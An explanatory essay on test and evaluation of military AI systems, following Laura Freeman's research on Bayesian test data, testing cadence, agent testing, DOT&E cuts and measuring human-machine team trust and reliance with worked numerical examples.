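*Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022), which Freeman co-authored, applied the idea to two drones. A cheap drone with a 5-megapixel camera stood in for a prototype, and a better one with a 21-megapixel camera for an early production model. Both were used to observe the same street with the same vehicle-detection program. Success with the cheap drone makes success with the better one more likely, by an amount that depends on how similar the two are. The paper presents a framework but gives no error rates, so it does not show how accurate such forecasts are. The DOT&E program later built web tools that let testers combine data from several phases in this way.

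Knowing what is inside a model should help testers judge how much an update matters. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (2023), Freeman, Wach and colleagues hypothesize that testers would need fewer samples if they could see the model, and fewer still if they also had access to its training data. They had not yet measured the reduction. If the hypothesis holds, the Pentagon could compare the price of data rights with the price of extra tests before it signs a contract.

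*Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) also matches the testing schedule to how a system changes. A system that never changes can be tested once, at the end of development, while one that its makers update periodically needs periodic tests. A system that learns in use needs nearly continuous testing, with set triggers for tests because nobody can check every input. It also needs a record long enough to reveal gradual drift. If a model retrains every night but its testers check it only on Fridays, a fault can remain in use for most of a week before anyone notices it.

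### Failures too rare to find

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, "On its own, testing is insufficient for assurance." The arithmetic supports them for rare disasters. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure, all under mission-like conditions. Few weapons programs could afford that many trials, and one software update could force them to start again.

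Freeman's approach can partly answer this objection by limiting what anyone claims. Three hundred trials can support a decision about routine use on clear days, but they are too few to estimate the rate of one-in-a-million failures. Engineers need safeguards against those failures that work even when the AI is wrong. The DOT&E program began this work with a case study of how operators of an uncrewed aircraft might lose the ability to switch off AI control during jamming, enemy deception or a communications failure. The researchers proposed backup systems and better operator displays, and suggested turning the failures they traced into test scenarios. The study was only a sketch, but it addresses shutdown, which is not among the themes of the 2021 paper.

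### Agents without a fixed task

The road classifier does one task, but an AI agent in a headquarters might both summarize reports and draft a plan of attack, using tools and choosing its own steps. Testers have no complete list of the agent's tasks, so they can't sample the conditions it will operate in the usual way.

Testing can start with the agent in a defined role. An agent that may only route supply requests, with a fixed set of tools and no authority to send orders, has an operating envelope that testers can explore. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), which Freeman co-authored, addressed agent testing before the current generation of agents existed. Under the 2025 framework by Lanus and colleagues, which covers language models, testers describe the problem the system will work on and what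 it will interact with. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites more recent proposals that go further by measuring how much of an agent's skill set a test exercises and by licensing adaptive systems on the basis of evidence.

Testers need to run whole tasks many times, as well as testing each skill separately, because errors accumulate across steps. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about two times in three, if its errors are independent and it doesn't catch them. The more freedom the agent has, the less testers can predict about the next run from earlier ones. Nobody has yet shown how to define an operating envelope for an agent that staff can ask to do anything, and in 2024 Freeman's team still listed applying its coverage methods to language models as future work.

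### Independent evidence after the cuts at DOT&E

DOT&E, which sponsored much of this research, has since shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that found redundant and nonessential functions beyond what the law requires. The office kept its legal duties, including overseeing operational tests of major weapons and reporting to Congress. Freeman is not known to have commented on the cuts.

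The armed services have their own agencies to run operational tests, so testing can continue, but a smaller DOT&E has less time to question the tests. In the fog example, a program office could truthfully report an error rate of 5 percent. Someone has to ask how foggy the mission will be, and that person's career should not depend on the program's success. Someone equally independent should decide how much weight old data deserve after an update.

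Other bodies can fill only part of the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes from a separate office under the department's research and engineering chief. It can help program testers collect better data, but it doesn't make them independent. University teams such as Freeman's can develop methods and check results, but they depend on Pentagon funding and have no legal power to demand a contractor's data.

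*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the core documents for buying software are also less specific about operating envelopes and about performance that varies by chance. Supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office supplies the detail. The office's successor, the Super Intelligence Office, must decide whether to keep that guidance up to date.

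## Testing the operator and the machine together

Freeman counted operators as part of the thing under test before she turned to AI. Freeman, Avery and Wojton (2017), in *Users Are Part of the System*, began with a fact about software. A program may be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, and its results will still vary once "error-prone humans" use it over unreliable networks. They therefore wanted testers to include the user in the experimental design, alongside conditions such as weather or terrain. (Freeman's CV gives the second author's name as McGinnity.)

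A longer abstract in the Test Science Research Document Library, an online collection of defense testing research, says operational testers should assess the quality of human-system interactions as well as technical performance, and measure how much results vary in addition to looking for bugs. The library credits only Avery and Wojton, so the wording may not be Freeman's.

Suppose testers give a supply-ordering program to four experienced clerks and four new ones, and have each clerk place orders over a fast network and a slow one. The code might pass every check, but the new clerks might still send many orders twice on the slow network because the screen doesn't confirm the first attempt. Engineers testing the program themselves would probably never make that mistake. Because the test varies both the clerks' experience and the network speed, testers can trace the problem to inexperience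 combined with delay, and the program office can choose between more training and a better screen.

### How much Freeman has said about teaming

Freeman's known public statements on how people and AI should work together consist of little more than one example she gave the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, in which a model alerts the people watching surveillance screens. She did not say how to test this arrangement.

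Such a test would have to include the people who watch the video. Suppose 1,000 video clips contain 5 real emergencies, and the program flags all 5 along with 2 percent of the harmless clips. The watch officer receives about 25 alerts, of which 20 are false, and may start to dismiss them. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook describes the same problem with a hypothetical chemical detector, whose developers penalize missed attacks so heavily that false alarms make it unusable. Missed emergencies are also dangerous, because an officer who has stopped watching the screens will not notice them. The guidebook warns that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks.

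Freeman also led the project "Metrics for Evaluating Human Agent Teaming," which MITRE's University Innovation Exchange funded in 2020–2021. The one-line entry in Freeman's CV does not describe the metrics or the results.

More is known about *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, on which Freeman is the fourth of nine authors. It is mainly about machines. Its running example is a network of satellites that watches shipping, with an AI controller that assigns each satellite its task. The authors sketch three tests:

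- **The controller alone.** Testers run it in simulation on historical shipping data, with suspicious vessels added.
- **One satellite.** Testers feed simulated inputs to real sensors in a laboratory.
- **The whole constellation with its ground crew.** Testers give the same ground teams several scenarios over chosen parts of the ocean and measure whether they accomplish the mission.

Only the test of the whole constellation includes human team members. Few people are qualified to control the constellation, so the authors choose a within-subject design, in which each team works under several conditions and is compared with itself. This removes much of the noise from differences in skill. The order of the scenarios has to vary, though, or testers may mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the conditions.

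All three tests are hypothetical. The ground crew takes part only after the satellites are in orbit, when designers can change very little. The Pentagon guidebook, drawing on work by the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, recommends putting AI in front of operational users early and often. For the satellites, the ground crew could try a mock-up of the ground station while the AI controller was still in simulation.

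### What testers can measure

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) has the fullest list of measures. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues developed its framework for DOT&E at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Freeman's former employer. Freeman co-wrote the 2017 document with Heather Wojton but is not an author of the framework.

Under their definition, people and machines form a team only if they pursue the same goal, affect the situation and coordinate their actions. A machine that only completes an assigned function is a tool. By that standard, Freeman's surveillance program is a tool, because it raises an alert and people do the rest. An example of a team is a drone that searches a collapsed building, a robot that pulls out the survivors the drone finds, and a medic who treats them.

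Wojton and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how such a team will perform just from knowing its members, or find its weaknesses from mission results alone. The medic might save everyone in a test because the survivors happened to be close together, even though the drone was sending the robot to them in a poor order. Testers would discover the problem only by recording who told what to whom, and when. The framework therefore covers what a team can do, how its members interact and what they achieve.

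The table paraphrases definitions from the framework. The methods in the right-hand column are examples, and a tester could choose others.

| Measure | Meaning | One way to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Team performance | Results of the joint effort, such as success and time taken | Score missions that people and machines carry out together |
| Reliance | The act of depending on another agent to reach a goal | Log which recommendations operators accept, reject or check |
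| Workload | The share of a person's mental or physical resources that a task uses | NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales |
| Situation awareness | Noticing what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next | Pause a simulation and ask operators what they expect |
| Trust | The attitude that an agent will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable | TOAST, a questionnaire on trust in automated systems |

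Trust influences how much an operator relies on a machine, but it is not the only factor. An exhausted operator may accept a recommendation from a program she distrusts because she has no time to check it. For this reason, the Department of Defense wants testers to measure workload both in normal conditions and, within safety limits, when things go wrong. It also wants measures of situation awareness that go beyond asking operators how aware they felt, since they do not know what they have missed.

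Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. Wojton and others checked the TOAST questionnaire on military-affiliated and civilian samples in 2019, according to the Test Science Research Document Library. In a 2022 study by Caitlan Fealing, people who used a good automated system trusted it about as much as they had expected to, while people who used a poor one trusted it less, case by case, than they had expected. The library's summary gives no figures, but the result suggests that an advance questionnaire is least reliable for bad systems, where testers most need to know what operators will do.

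Measures of the team itself are the least developed. The Department of Defense considers some measures of cooperation and shared awareness well studied, but it calls the ability to assess a team's quality new and incomplete. Very little research connects the resources each member has, such as attention or computing power, with how well the team works, so testers have trouble predicting how a team that succeeded in one scenario will do in another.

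### A hundred recommendations

Suppose a program reviews 100 surveillance clips, recommends "report" or "ignore" for each, and is right 90 times. An operator who rejects a recommendation does the opposite, so rejecting a wrong one produces a correct decision.

A program makes 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Two operators, Diaz and Novak, each accept 90 and reject 10. Diaz picks the 10 at random. Novak looks for signs of trouble and rejects 8 of the wrong recommendations and 2 correct ones.

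| Operator | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Diaz | about 1 | about 9 | about 82 |
| Novak | 8 | 2 | 96 |

Diaz would make more correct decisions by accepting every recommendation from the program. Rejecting a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision and rejecting a right one removes one, so an operator's rejections help only if more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong.

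Diaz accepted 90 percent of the recommendations from a program that is right 90 percent of the time, so on average Diaz's trust is perfectly calibrated. Diaz and Novak could also get the same trust score on a questionnaire. But Novak accepted 98 percent of the right recommendations and 20 percent of the wrong ones, while Diaz accepted about 90 percent of both. Testers who want to know whether operators rely on a system wisely should report the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations separately.

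The Department of Defense partly addresses this problem by telling testers to measure trust across operational conditions. Suppose 20 of the clips were filmed at night and contain 8 of the program's 10 errors. An operator who rejected every night recommendation would score only 86, because 12 of those 20 were right. But if people judge 90 percent of night clips correctly on their own, an operator could accept the 80 daytime recommendations (78 right) and judge the 20 night clips unaided (18 right). That operator would also score 96, without Novak's skill at spotting errors.

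This is probably the strongest argument for Freeman's approach to trust. An operator can use test results that map the operating envelope to decide where to focus limited attention, which an average score doesn't allow. But those results are enough only if testers have also measured how well people do without the program. If people working unaided were right on only half of the night clips, having them judge those clips would lower the total to 88, and accepting all of the program's answers would be better.

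Finding out whether operators catch errors takes a large test. Novak faced only 10 wrong recommendations, and catching 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Testers could plant extra errors, but operators who see many errors become more suspicious than they would be in service. Adding clips for each operator helps only partly, because it doesn't add more people. If eight operators judge 100 clips each, the 800 decisions come from only eight people, and a ninth might behave quite differently. A 2019 article by Haman, Avery and Wojton in the Test Science Research Document Library recommends mixed-effects models for such grouped data, because they account for the similarity between results from the same group.

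### Do explanations help people rely on AI wisely?

Freeman lists explanation among the things that build trust, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps operators know when to reject a program's answer. In Karen Feigh's experiment, people who saw more of the system's information trusted it less but were better at judging it. Myke Cohen, a scientist at the research company Aptima, reports in Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026) that substantial evidence shows transparent design can increase trust without improving decisions. The essay gives no figures for the size of the effect or how often it occurs.

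The two findings are compatible because an explanation can expose a mistake or just sound convincing. For example, if the explanation for a flagged clip is that it shows a crowd, the operator can see that the crowd is a wedding. But suppose Novak starts to receive fluent explanations and now rejects only 3 recommendations, all of them wrong. Novak's trust has gone up, but the score has fallen from 96 to 93 because 5 more errors get through.

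Language models make the second effect more likely. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* that these models often give explanations after the fact that do not match the process behind the answer. An operator can check whether the stated reason is a good one but cannot assume that the model used it to reach the answer.

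Cohen imagines an airport security officer and a triage clinician who each see that an AI is "90% confident." The officer may search the bag anyway, because missing a bomb would be catastrophic. The clinician may find the figure implausibly high for a diagnosis. Both reactions are reasonable, so testers can't judge a confidence display without the people who will use it and the decisions they will face.

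The guidebook recommends measuring how explanations affect mission performance and users' decisions, but notes that no ready-made measure exists. A within-subject test would suit the surveillance program. Each operator would judge some clips with explanations and some without, in varying order, and the testers would compare how often the operator accepted right and wrong recommendations in each condition. A third condition could replace the explanations with a short summary of test results by time of day, to test Freeman's view directly. Freeman is not known to have run an experiment of this kind.

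### The team as the thing to evaluate

Cohen argues more broadly in Small Wars Journal that engineers can no longer judge a human-machine team just by how appropriately the user trusts the automation, because AI now shapes what people see and prioritize before they decide anything. Cohen describes trustworthiness as "a property of the collective as a whole" and says evaluators should study how people and AI interpret each other, how quickly they catch errors, and how their decisions change over time. Cohen cites the August 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians after a vehicle was misidentified, as a case of people misinterpreting information under time pressure.

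The argument for testing the interaction is sound, and the 100 recommendations support it, since the same program yields anything from 82 to 96 correct decisions. The redefinition of trustworthiness is less helpful, because a single verdict on the whole team doesn't help anyone decide whether to retrain the model or the crew after a failure. Steinmetz and colleagues, mostly from the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, avoid this problem by separating the user's trust from the system's trustworthiness. They score from 1 to 4 how thoroughly developers have examined a system. For performance, a system reaches level 4 only if developers have also measured how well people do their own task with it.

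Freeman's work is partly consistent with Cohen's argument. The 2017 document includes users in the experiment, and the satellite framework evaluates the ground crew and the constellation together by whether they accomplish the mission. Her later work on AI assurance covers operators less. The 2021 adoption paper has no separate measure of the team, and the coverage tools from the DOT&E program deal with data. Neither the 2017 abstracts nor the satellite framework includes detailed measures of interaction like those Wojton and colleagues set out.

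The main practical objection to Cohen's program is that experiments with people are slow, and developers may release a new model before testers have finished with the old one. Cohen accepts that nobody can run a full human trial for every improvement and proposes finding thresholds at which a change in the model is likely to affect joint decisions.

Overall accuracy alone would be a poor threshold for deciding when to retest the crew with the program. Suppose an update to the surveillance program raises its score from 90 to 94 out of 100 clips, with 19 of the 20 night clips now right but only 75 of the 80 daytime ones. The operators, who learned their habits on the old version, still judge the night clips themselves and accept the program's answers on the daytime ones. They get 18 night clips and 75 daytime clips right, so the team's total falls from 96 to 93 even though the program has improved.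 Freeman's practice of breaking errors down by condition would show that the program's weak spot had moved from night to day, and that shift is a better trigger for a new trial with the crew than any change in the average.
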